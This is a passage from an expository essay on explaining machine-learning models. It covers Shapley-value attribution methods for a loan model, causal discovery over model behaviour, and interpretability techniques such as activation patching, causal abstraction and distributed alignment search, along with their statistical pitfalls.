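Chen and colleagues propose that the marginal method is right for people who want to be "true to the model" and the conditional method for people who want to be "true to the data". They support this with two tests. In one, they trained a model to predict defaults on real loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by their shares and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is unsurprising, since the marginal method measures the effect of resetting one input and leaving the others alone. The test also provides no evidence about whether the applicants would have repaid.

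The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, and fitted a regression that drops most of its inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. When the activity of several genes is correlated, such a regression may keep one and drop the rest. The marginal method then gives the dropped genes no credit, even if they were the real causes, while the conditional method spreads credit among the correlated genes. The marginal method did better with a regression that spreads weight among correlated inputs, so part of the problem was the choice of model.

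Watson similarly recommends marginal measures for auditing a model and conditional ones for learning about the system it represents. The first recommendation seems right, but the second is too generous, because a measure can reflect the data without reflecting the causes. Conditional shares depend only on the model and the associations in the records, and they give savings 3.5 points even though savings have no effect on repayment. The gene test couldn't reveal this problem because all the causes of the simulated response were among the inputs. Watson does add that anyone studying the system should also build a causal model of it, and in the lending example everything we learn about the causes of repayment comes from the causal model.

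Conditional attributions can mislead even without a hidden common cause. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, which 15% of them have. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates they ate, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient's reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the probability of diabetes is over 99%. After a breakfast with 100 units, the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. Given the high reading, a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes because it offers another explanation, so its Shapley value is negative. Someone could easily misread this as showing that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

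This is *collider bias*, in which two independent causes of the same effect become associated once we know the effect. Martin and Haufe avoid it by intervening on the other inputs instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading by hand would make it useless as evidence about either cause, so breakfast correctly gets a share of zero.

However, their method still observes the input whose share it calculates, so it is vulnerable to hidden common causes, which Martin and Haufe assume are absent. When applied to repayment in the lending example, the method gives income 10 points. It gives savings 3.5 points again, which is the average of 7 and 0. People with savings of 10 score 7 points above the mean, and savings add 0 points once we have set income to 40. The shares therefore add up to 13.5, although there are only 10 points to divide.

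### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the marginal method is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Watson reports an example from Hooker and Mentch in which a medical model's inputs include sex and pregnancy. If we fill in pregnancy at random, the model makes predictions for pregnant men. Its training data contained none, so its output for them may be almost anything, and pregnancy may seem to matter a great deal only because those outputs are erratic.

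The lending example has a milder version of the problem. Only about 2% of people with an income of 40 have savings below 6, but the marginal method fills in savings below 6 in 24% of cases. This doesn't matter for the bank's linear model, which follows the same equation everywhere. A more flexible model could match that equation for realistic applicants and still return wild predictions for unusual ones, and those predictions would affect everybody's shares.

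Defenders of the marginal method can reply that a form can describe a pregnant man even though no such patient could exist. How the program responds to that entry is a real fact about the program, and it matters to someone checking how it handles typing errors or fraud. This reply is good for programmers but less convincing for a patient, who wants to know what distinguished their case from other actual cases. The patient's explanation shouldn't depend on how the model treats people who don't exist.

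Software defaults often determine which method is used in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used programs default to the marginal method, even though it is known to exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. The conditional method avoids most impossible inputs but requires an estimate of how the missing inputs are distributed given every possible combination of the others. The paper notes that two leading packages for such estimates don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, so a user can't tell whether a difference between 3.5 and 4 is more than estimation error.

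### The causal method needs a causal graph

The causal shares of 8 and 2 depend on the assumption that income affects savings. The bank's model and records are also compatible with other causal assumptions, which give different shares. If savings affect income instead, perhaps because people invest them, v(I) is 40 and v(S) is 41, so income gets 4.5 points and savings 5.5. If neither affects the other and family wealth raises both, the shares are 6 and 4, as in the marginal method.

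Heskes and colleagues compare several graphs in this way, but they don't require users to know the whole graph. Users need only a rough causal order and a judgement about whether inputs at the same stage affect each other or share a hidden common cause. For the bicycle model, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. Such an order is uncontroversial for seasons, but much more contentious for income, health and education.

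*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when the two variables are independent given some of the others. This sometimes also determines the direction of the remaining links. But with only income and savings, the algorithm keeps the link because they are correlated, and the data fit an arrow in either direction. The standard algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it is unreliable where such causes are the main worry.

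If we do know the graph, we might use *asymmetric* attributions, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends them for measuring the importance of genes. In the lending example, income must then come first, and it gets all 10 points. This matches the result for repayment, but only because the applicant's savings are exactly what we would expect from their income. For someone with the same income but savings of 12, the asymmetric method gives savings 4 points of the prediction, although savings still contribute nothing to repayment.

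When one input affects the prediction through another, the usual average over both orders splits that effect between the two. *RelShap* (2026) shows that in a linear model where one input completely determines another, half of the second input's marginal share moves to the first. Our applicant's shares change in the same way, from 6 and 4 to 8 and 2. But there is no obvious reason why half is the right amount.

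The asymmetric method avoids the split but can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1, each input gets ¼. If we declare that the first input comes before the second in the causal order and change nothing else, the first gets 0 and the second gets ½.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that many disputes about explaining models persist because researchers leave their causal assumptions unstated and confuse questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. The methods above support this diagnosis. Karimi also claims to prove that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for accurate explanations. However, he defines an accurate answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so the proof doesn't add much to the definition. It also matters which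 causal model we mean, because we can find the marginal shares from the program and the borrowers' records alone, without a causal model of borrowers.

### What the averages hide

Even if we know which question we are asking, a Shapley value may not be the answer. The applicant's prediction would be 10 points lower if income were average and savings followed, and 6 points lower if income were average and something held savings at 10. The causal share for income is the average of these, 8, but neither intervention lowers the prediction by 8 points. Similarly, in the example of the two yes-or-no inputs, each input contributes either 0 or ½, but its share is ¼.

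The averages can even hide an effect completely. *Null importance* (2026) proves that an input with no causal effect gets a causal Shapley value of zero, but notes that an input with an effect can also get zero, because its contributions can cancel. Take an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 9, whose prediction is 42. Adding savings first raises the prediction from 34 to 36, while adding savings after income lowers it from 44 to 42. These contributions of +2 and −2 average to zero, even though each extra unit in the savings field would raise this applicant's prediction by 2.

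Shapley values by themselves don't meet Woodward's definition. An applicant who learns that savings contributed 4 points can't work out what savings of 11.5 would have done. If they also knew that the model was linear and that average savings were 8, they could recover the coefficient, 4/2 = 2, but few applicants know this and few modern models are linear. The values of v that go into the average are more informative. For example, "With your savings and a typical income, the model would on average have predicted 38" answers a what-if question. The bank could report all of these values if there were two inputs, but with 20 there are far too many, which is why people want a summary.

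### Learning a graph of the model's behaviour

Dividing an image model's prediction among its inputs gives every pixel a share, but a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, start from Woodward's account and look for causes of the prediction among features that people recognize, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They train the model on pixels as usual, then use images that people have labelled with such features to learn a causal graph over the features and the model's prediction. Their only fixed assumption is that the prediction doesn't affect the features.

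The algorithm they use, called FCI, works like the PC algorithm but allows for hidden common causes. It can return three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

- a single arrow, if the feature is a cause of the prediction;
- a double-headed arrow, if the feature doesn't affect the prediction but the two share a hidden common cause;
- an arrow with a circle at its tail, if the feature may be a cause but the algorithm can't rule out a hidden common cause.

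Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Each image's correct answer depended only on whether it contained a vertical bar or a circle, but images with circles were also more likely to contain rectangles. A neural network learned to answer correctly 81% of the time. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as a human labeller might. FCI still identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's output. It linked rectangles to the output by a double-headed arrow, which correctly indicates that something missing from the list affects both. An ordinary measure of association would have ranked rectangles as important.

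In a network that sorts birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes. SHAP highlighted regions of the bird, but these regions can't separate a wing's shape from its pattern because both occupy the same pixels.

The results for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays are less convincing. FCI picked out three conditions, including fluid around the lungs. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because doctors associate these conditions with pneumonia. But there were only 239 images, and the healthy ones were chosen because the radiologist had reported no findings, so any listed condition could appear only in an image with pneumonia. This makes it hard to tell whether the network responded to these three conditions or to some other sign of illness that accompanied them.

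The approach explains how a model behaves in general, not why it returned one particular output. It needs only the model's predictions, so an outsider could use it to audit a company that keeps its program secret. But it has the difficulties of learning causes from observation, which experiments on a model avoid. The list of features may be incomplete, the statistical tests can err, and the result can't be checked against the true causal graph because nobody knows it.

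An experiment is more direct when someone can alter the image itself. Sani and colleagues describe researchers who compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings. The researchers found that the markings changed how likely a commercial program was to classify a lesion as cancer. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When someone crudely recoloured the hand to make it lighter, the label changed to "monocular". The recolouring may have changed more than the apparent skin colour, so it was not an ideal intervention, but it gave Google a specific fault to look for.

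## Intervening inside a neural network

Someone who has a neural network's parameters can change its internal values as well as its inputs. The network is arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. An equation therefore gives each activation's value from its direct causes, so the network is already a causal model. We intervene on an activation by overwriting it and then running the later layers.

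The computer can also record every activation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with a science of the mind in which researchers could record and alter every neuron in a brain. Many philosophers and psychologists have argued that such researchers would still be far from explaining thought.

A neural network has too many variables for an explanation to include them all. BERT, an early language model, has 12 layers with 768 activations for each word or part of a word, so a sentence of 20 words produces 184,320 of them. The full list of equations answers every what-if question about the computation, but nobody could use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, use the term "re-description fallacy" for the idea that we can settle how a model achieves something by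 saying that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. A usable explanation needs a few well-chosen variables, and we need a way to test the choice.

### Information that does nothing

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a tiny network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has three hidden units (units between the inputs and the output). The first computes a + b, the second a + b + c and the third c. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units have the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

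A common way to study a network is to train a second, smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict something from the network's activations. A probe on the first hidden unit will recover a + b perfectly, but this sum has no effect on the output, which is still 6 if we overwrite the unit with 9. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network first adds a and b and then adds c.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might make this possible, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. They follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in requiring three things before we say that an activation represents a feature: it carries information about the feature, the network uses that information in its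 task, and the activation can misrepresent the feature. Probing addresses only the first requirement.

To find out what the network uses, we have to intervene. The crudest method, *ablation*, disables some units and looks at what gets worse. *Activation patching* is more informative. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps:

1. Run a language model on "The capital of France is" and save all its activations. It answers "Paris".
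2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the German prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the French prompt.

If "Paris" becomes much more likely in the third run, that component carries something that makes a difference to the answer. Repeating the third run for each component shows where such information travels. Patching a whole component meets Woodward's conditions on an intervention fairly easily, because the overwritten activation no longer depends on earlier layers and the researcher chooses its new value.

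The map doesn't show what information the component carries. It might be the country, the city, or only the fact that the answer begins with a P. We can narrow this down if we have a hypothesis specific enough to predict the result of each patch.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose we have another network that adds three whole numbers a, b and c, each between 0 and 9, and we don't know how it works. We hypothesize that it first computes P = a + b and then P + c, and that a particular hidden state represents P. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and, partway through, replace that state with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, P is now 4 + 5 = 9 while c is still 3, so the output should be 12. Without the replacement, the network outputs 6 for the first input and 15 for the second.

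In an *interchange intervention*, we perform the same operation as in activation patching, once on the network and once on the hypothesis, and compare the results. The input we run is the *base*, and the input that supplies the replacement is the *source*.

An output of 12 is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patched network would also output 12 if the state carried a + c (4 + 6 + 2) or b + c (5 + 6 + 1). Using (4, 6, 9) as the source instead distinguishes these possibilities.

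| What the state carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. For a network this small we can try them all.

### When a simple model fits a complicated one

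If the network and the hypothesis agree after every matching intervention, the hypothesis is a *causal abstraction* of the network. To state this exactly, let L be the detailed causal model (the network) and H the simple one (the two-step addition). We need a translation τ from states of L to values of H's variables, and a rule ω that matches each intervention i on L with an intervention on H. Then H is an abstraction of L if

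τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a match. We can intervene on the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and we must end up in the same place. In the simplest version, each variable of H has its own set of units in L.

Trained networks rarely pass such a strict test, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, which is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the hypothesis. Interpreting a low score requires a baseline, because even a state that has no effect on the output can score above zero. If we patch such a state, the network still returns a + b + c, which is the predicted answer whenever the source has the same a + b as the base. That is true of 6.7% of the million pairs, so the useless state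 scores 6.7%. A state that carries a + c instead of a + b also scores 6.7%, even though it passed our first test. If the output is only yes or no, a useless state may score around 50%.

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this method to BERT. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% of the hardest test sentences right, while an older type of network got 46%. One hypothesis was that BERT computes the relation between the two sentences' object phrases and uses it to produce its answer.

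They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million interchanges between them. At the best location, in BERT's fourth layer, they found a set of 383 examples within which every interchange came out as the hypothesis predicted. For the older network, the largest such set had seven examples. Interventions were far more discriminating than probes, which detected information about the relation almost everywhere they were applied in BERT.

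The comparison between the two networks is convincing, but the support for this particular hypothesis is weaker. When the researchers made the variable also depend on the subject noun of the first sentence, the largest set had 372 examples, nearly as many as the original 383. When they used the verb instead, it had 356. They also selected the 383 examples by checking which ones fitted the hypothesis, so we can't use the result to predict whether the explanation applies to a new sentence.

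### Finding P when no unit carries it

In that study, Geiger, Lu and colleagues matched each variable with particular blocks of activations. A network has no need to keep its variables so tidily apart. Suppose our adding network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.8P − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6P + 0.8c,

and its output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which works out as P + c. For (1, 2, 3), the units are 0.6 and 4.2, and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), they are 3.6 and 10.2, and the output is 15. If we patch the first unit from the second run into the first, the output is 6.6. If we patch the second unit, it is 14.4. Neither is 12, and we might conclude that the network never computes P.

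But the two activations together encode P as 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and c as −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. If we plot the activations as a point on a graph, we can rotate the axes until one measures P and the other measures c. We can then change P from 3 to 9, leave c at 3, and rotate the axes back. This gives h₁ = 5.4 and h₂ = 7.8, and the output is 12.

Here we could read the correct angle off the equations. In a real network nobody knows it, and the sheet of paper has hundreds of dimensions. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, finds it by training:

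1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that P may occupy. Start with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
2. Run many interchange interventions on the chosen dimensions and compare the outputs with those the hypothesis predicts.
3. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat. The network's own weights never change.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should output yes if both pairs match or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no if only one does, as in (A, B, C, C). The researchers hypothesized that the network first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the search for a rotation found one with an accuracy of 100%. A systematic search over groups of individual units reached at most 60%, and the unit-by-unit alignment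 closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. A rival hypothesis, that the layer passes on the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, which is chance.

The rival's failure matters because it shows that the search can't make just any hypothesis fit. Still, the 100% accuracy is the best of three attempts, and it was measured on the same interventions used to find the rotation.

A second experiment tested BERT on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first implies the second because every taxi is a car. The search found a part of the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then found that they could split this part, with 98% accuracy, into a piece for "taxi" and a piece for "car". The layer was storing the two words and hadn't yet compared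 them. The first result alone would have supported the wrong conclusion that it had.

### Attention weights

Many people hope to explain a language model by looking at its *attention weights*, without any such search. Nearly all recent language models are transformers, which keep a separate set of activations for each word and move information between words through components called attention heads. For each word, a head averages values computed from the words in the text, using attention weights that add up to 1. A bank might highlight the most heavily weighted words in an application and say that they explain the refusal.

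Attention weights alone don't explain a head's output in Woodward's sense, because we can't tell from them how the output would change if the weights or the words were different. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If both words supply the value 2, the weighted average is 2 whatever the weights are. If the first word supplies 0 and the second 5, the average is 0.5, and all of it comes from the second word, despite its lower weight.

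Weights are also hard to intervene on one at a time. Because they add up to 1, raising one lowers another, and if the output changes, we can't tell which of the two changes caused it. We could overwrite a single weight and let the total exceed 1, but the later layers would then receive a kind of average that never occurred in training.

Millière and Buckner conclude that pictures of attention are far from enough to support strong claims about how information flows through a network. They note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in trained models without much effect on performance.

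Attention can still be part of a good explanation if we also know what information the heads move and what happens to that information afterwards. Millière and Buckner's example is a pair of heads that work together. The first records, at each word, which word came before it. The second, known as an *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". We can use this account to answer what-if questions. If the text had begun "the cat slept", the same heads would have raised the probability of "slept".

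### Algorithms as explanations

Psychologists often explain behavior by describing the steps people go through, without mentioning neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that such explanations are causal explanations in Woodward's sense, whose variables come from an algorithm. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, perhaps after we re-describe the network's states in different coordinates, as we did by turning the graph paper.

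Causal abstraction gives a fairly precise answer to the old philosophical question of when a physical system carries out a computation. According to early theories, it does so if we can match its states with the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that such matches are so easy to find that, on these theories, almost anything computes almost everything. David Chalmers and others replied that the match must also preserve causes and effects, including those in cases that never occur. Causal abstraction is one way to spell out this requirement, and we can test whether a neural network meets it.

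Patching also brings Woodward's account of explanation closer to the mechanists'. A mechanist can use it to find which parts of a network matter and how they affect each other, but those parts can be directions in activation space, which nobody could physically locate in the machine.

### Several algorithms, one network

Suppose the hidden layer of an adding network just copies a, b and c, and the output adds all three at once. The hypothesis that this network computes a + b first seems wrong, but it scores 100% after a rotation that turns the three units into one direction for a + b, one for a − b and one for c. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and we replace the value of a + b with the 9 from (4, 5, 6), a − b stays at −1, so the three units become 4, 5 and 3. The output is then 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The same holds for every pair of inputs.

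The hypotheses that the network first computes a + c and that it first computes b + c also score 100%, each with a different rotation. The check that exposed BERT's stored words can't help here, because each sum occupies a single direction, which has no smaller parts to search.

This problem also arises outside invented examples. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

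How serious this is depends on what we claim. Each of the three hypotheses predicts the effects of certain patches, and all the predictions are true. The hypotheses conflict only if we add that one of them gives the only order in which the network adds. A fourth hypothesis, that the layer carries a, b and c separately, also scores 100%. It predicts the effects of every intervention the other three cover, and of others, such as replacing a alone.

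Testing rival hypotheses can also distinguish networks. In the network with two rotated units, the hidden layer contains only P and c. Those two numbers don't determine a + c, so no rotation would make the hypothesis that the network computes a + c first succeed. A perfect score for P is much stronger evidence in that network, but we learn this only by trying to make the other hypotheses fit.

The problem gets much worse if we allow translations more complicated than rotations. Suppose someone claims that the copying network first checks whether a is odd. The algorithm sets E to 1 if a is odd and 0 if it is even, sets H to half of a, rounded down, and outputs 2H + E + b + c. This adds the numbers correctly. To test the claim, we translate the first unit into H and E, replace E and translate back. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), E changes from 1 to 0, so the first unit becomes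 0 and the output is 5, matching the algorithm's output. The algorithm passes every other test too, although our translation checks whether a is odd and nothing in the network does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a general result of this kind, which Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. It applies to any network that performs a task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers. If we put no limit on the translation, every algorithm for the task is a perfect abstraction of the network under some translation, so the network implements all of them. In practice the translations can be very hard to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments even a multi-layered network couldn't learn them.

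One response is to allow only rotations and other linear translations, as most researchers already do. Many variables in language models do seem to have their own direction, but the restriction doesn't work for every network. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. No rotation separates the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but there may be some that nobody has found. The copying network also shows that several algorithms can fit the same network even when only rotations are allowed.

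Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept Sutter and colleagues' result. They argue that there is nothing wrong with the strange translations on a purely interventionist view, since each one gives perfect control over the network, but that many of them have no value as explanations. We almost always want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as to explain the behaviour we have already observed. A child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and compare the verdicts, should be able to do the same with arrows. If the child can't, we were wrong about the method the child was using.

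Some evidence supports this standard. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating variables with linear translations helped predict how language models would do on altered versions of a task, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two others used a different currency.

If we found the direction for a + b in the adding network using numbers up to 9, it would still work on 14 and 25. A translation into odd and even fitted as a table of ten entries would have no entry for 14. So the standard rules out translations that merely memorize, but it doesn't rule out any of a + b, a + c or b + c in the copying network, because all three extend to any numbers.

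### States that never occur

When we patched a + b into the copying network, the hidden units became 4, 5 and 3, which is the state that the input (4, 5, 3) would have produced. With the source (4, 6, 9), they become 4.5, 5.5 and 3, a state that no whole-number input produces. The output is still correct because this network only adds, but a network that had memorized a table of sums might output anything when given a 4.5. Pregnant men raised the same problem for attributions, but it is harder to notice here because people can't tell by looking that an activation is strange.

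A patch can also work by a route that the network never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues for this problem, and a small example shows how it can arise. Suppose a network has three hidden units:

- r equals a + b + c.
- u equals a + b, but no later unit reads it.
- d is 0 for every input.

The output is r + 2d. In every normal run d is 0, so the output is simply r.

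If we patch the direction halfway between u and d in the base (1, 2, 3), using its value from (4, 5, 6), u rises from 3 to 6 and d rises from 0 to 3. The output is 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. The patch succeeds for all million pairs, so a researcher searching for P would find it with a perfect score. But in normal runs u has no effect on the output and d never changes. The patch works by using information from u to change d, which then changes the output.

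The direction is a cause of the output in Woodward's sense, since changing it changes the output. But the network does not use the direction when it adds. We can show this by patching both units completely, so that u is 9 and d is 0, as in a real run on (4, 5, 6). The output stays at 6. Whenever a patch along one direction succeeds, it makes sense to check whether replacing the whole group of units also has an effect.

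A network can also have spare routes that it does use. Suppose two units both carry P, and the output is c plus the larger of the two. Resetting either unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries P, so ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Patching one of them is no more reliable. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the larger value is 9 and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. With the inputs swapped, the larger value is still 9 and the output is 15, but the hypothesis predicts 3 + 6 = 9. Over all pairs of inputs, the accuracy is 53%.

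Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, when two causes are each enough to produce the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that overdetermination is common in large networks and especially affects methods based on intervention. More data of the same sort won't help, but better interventions can. In this example, patching both units together gives the right answer every time.

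### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan measures so many places that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and many patterns in its activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was favourable. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 independent tests on noise will produce about ten significant results. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove most of them.

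A probe on the same random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and no correction for the number of tests removes this result. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so a probe can presumably still learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "superb". The activations carry information about sentiment, but the network has not learned to recognize it.

Other methods have the same weakness. *Sparse autoencoders* rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers have used them to extract millions of features from large language models, including one in Anthropic's Claude that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also produce seemingly meaningful features from networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*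 cites similar findings for saliency maps, searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and causal abstraction, the last from Sutter and colleagues.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already tried their search on random networks that answered the question about pairs of objects at chance level. In small networks, the search couldn't raise the accuracy. When the hidden layer was much larger than the 16 numbers in the input, the accuracy rose, because the search had so many random directions to choose from. They take these results as a sign that the search can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The results seem at least as much a warning about using the search on the networks people most want to explain, which have very large layers.

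As a remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same design but random weights, and counting a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. For example, if a trained network scores higher than all of 99 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. Some researchers already make such comparisons. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a language model was given a story about someone emptying beakers. The researchers patched in activations for one beaker from a different story, in which that beaker had been emptied, and the model's continuations then more often treated both beakers as empty. The same patch did nothing useful in a network with random weights.

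*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this test a low bar. A random network can't add, so an explanation of a network that can add will usually beat it. All three hypotheses about the copying network would pass easily. A harder test is to compare the trained network with one that does the same task differently, or with an earlier stage of its own training. The paper suggests partly trained networks, along with networks in which only one block of weights is random. Each comparison tests something different, such as whether the finding depends on what the network learned or was already present in its inputs.

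### Saying what a test could show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers state more exactly what each finding is supposed to establish. Researchers would specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. The paper uses Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question: which variables are associated, what an intervention would change, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

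The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher may say that this intervention changes refusals on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work on prompts that use a new trick to get around refusals.

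This is good advice. For the copying network, it would lead to an honest report that patching this direction changes the output as the hypothesis P = a + b predicts, and that equally good directions exist for a + c and b + c. But following the advice doesn't make the evidence stronger. Someone still has to think of the rival explanations, and nobody can list them all for a large network.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues seem too pessimistic about particular cases. They say that we mostly can't verify what a model would have answered to the same prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. We can't verify this kind of claim about a patient, because we can't go back and withhold the drug. But with a network we can usually rerun the prompt with the same random choices, overwrite the activations and read the answer. A claim in ordinary words is harder to check, such as the claim that the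 model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful. To test that, we need to know which change to the activations amounts to recognizing harm, and we can't learn this by rerunning the prompt.

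## What makes one explanation deeper than another

The bank refuses our applicant because the model predicts 44 and the bank requires 47. Several explanations of this refusal can be true at once. We could cite the income on the form, the equation f = 0.6I + 2S, or the records of past borrowers that the bank used to fit the equation. If the model were a neural network, we could also cite its internal states. Woodward's definition sets only a minimum standard for an explanation, so we need a way to compare the explanations that meet it.

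### Answering more what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward propose that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalization answers more what-if questions about the explanandum. Depth is therefore a matter of invariance, the range of changes under which a generalization stays correct. A generalization can improve on another in several ways:

- It can be more accurate over the same range. If we measure the strength of gravity at a particular place more exactly, we can better predict how long objects take to fall there.
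- It can hold over a wider range, or one that better surrounds the actual case. An equation that stays correct whether a variable rises or falls is better than one that only works when it falls.
- It can be less sensitive to how a change comes about. The gardener's equation fails if all the season's water arrives on the last day. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water could handle this.
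- It can turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration. Newton's laws also tell us how long the fall would take if the Earth had a different mass or radius.

Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that the last of these may be the most fundamental. It also allows one generalization to explain another. For example, Newton's laws explain why Galileo's law holds on Earth and what would replace it on Mars.

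We can deepen the bank's equation in the same way. If the borrowers in its records saved a proportion s of their income instead of a fifth, the fitted model would be

f = (1 − 2s)I + 2S.

This is the bank's equation when s = 0.2. For our applicant's form, it gives a prediction of 60 − 80s, which is 44 when s = 0.2 and 28 when s = 0.4. So we can use it, unlike the bank's equation, to work out what the model would have predicted from the same form if past borrowers had had different saving habits.

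Covering more kinds of object doesn't make an explanation deeper. Galileo's law combined with Boyle's law applies to both falling stones and gases, but the combination doesn't explain any better than Galileo's law alone why a particular stone took three seconds to fall. Similarly, one neural circuit might occur in both snails and humans, and another in only one species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit have greater *scope* (they apply to more systems), but they may not identify more of what the circuit's behaviour depends on.

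Depth can also conflict with accuracy. A physiological theory of plant growth would answer many questions that the gardener's equation can't, yet it might predict the height of this plant less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that depth has more than one dimension.

### The complete description

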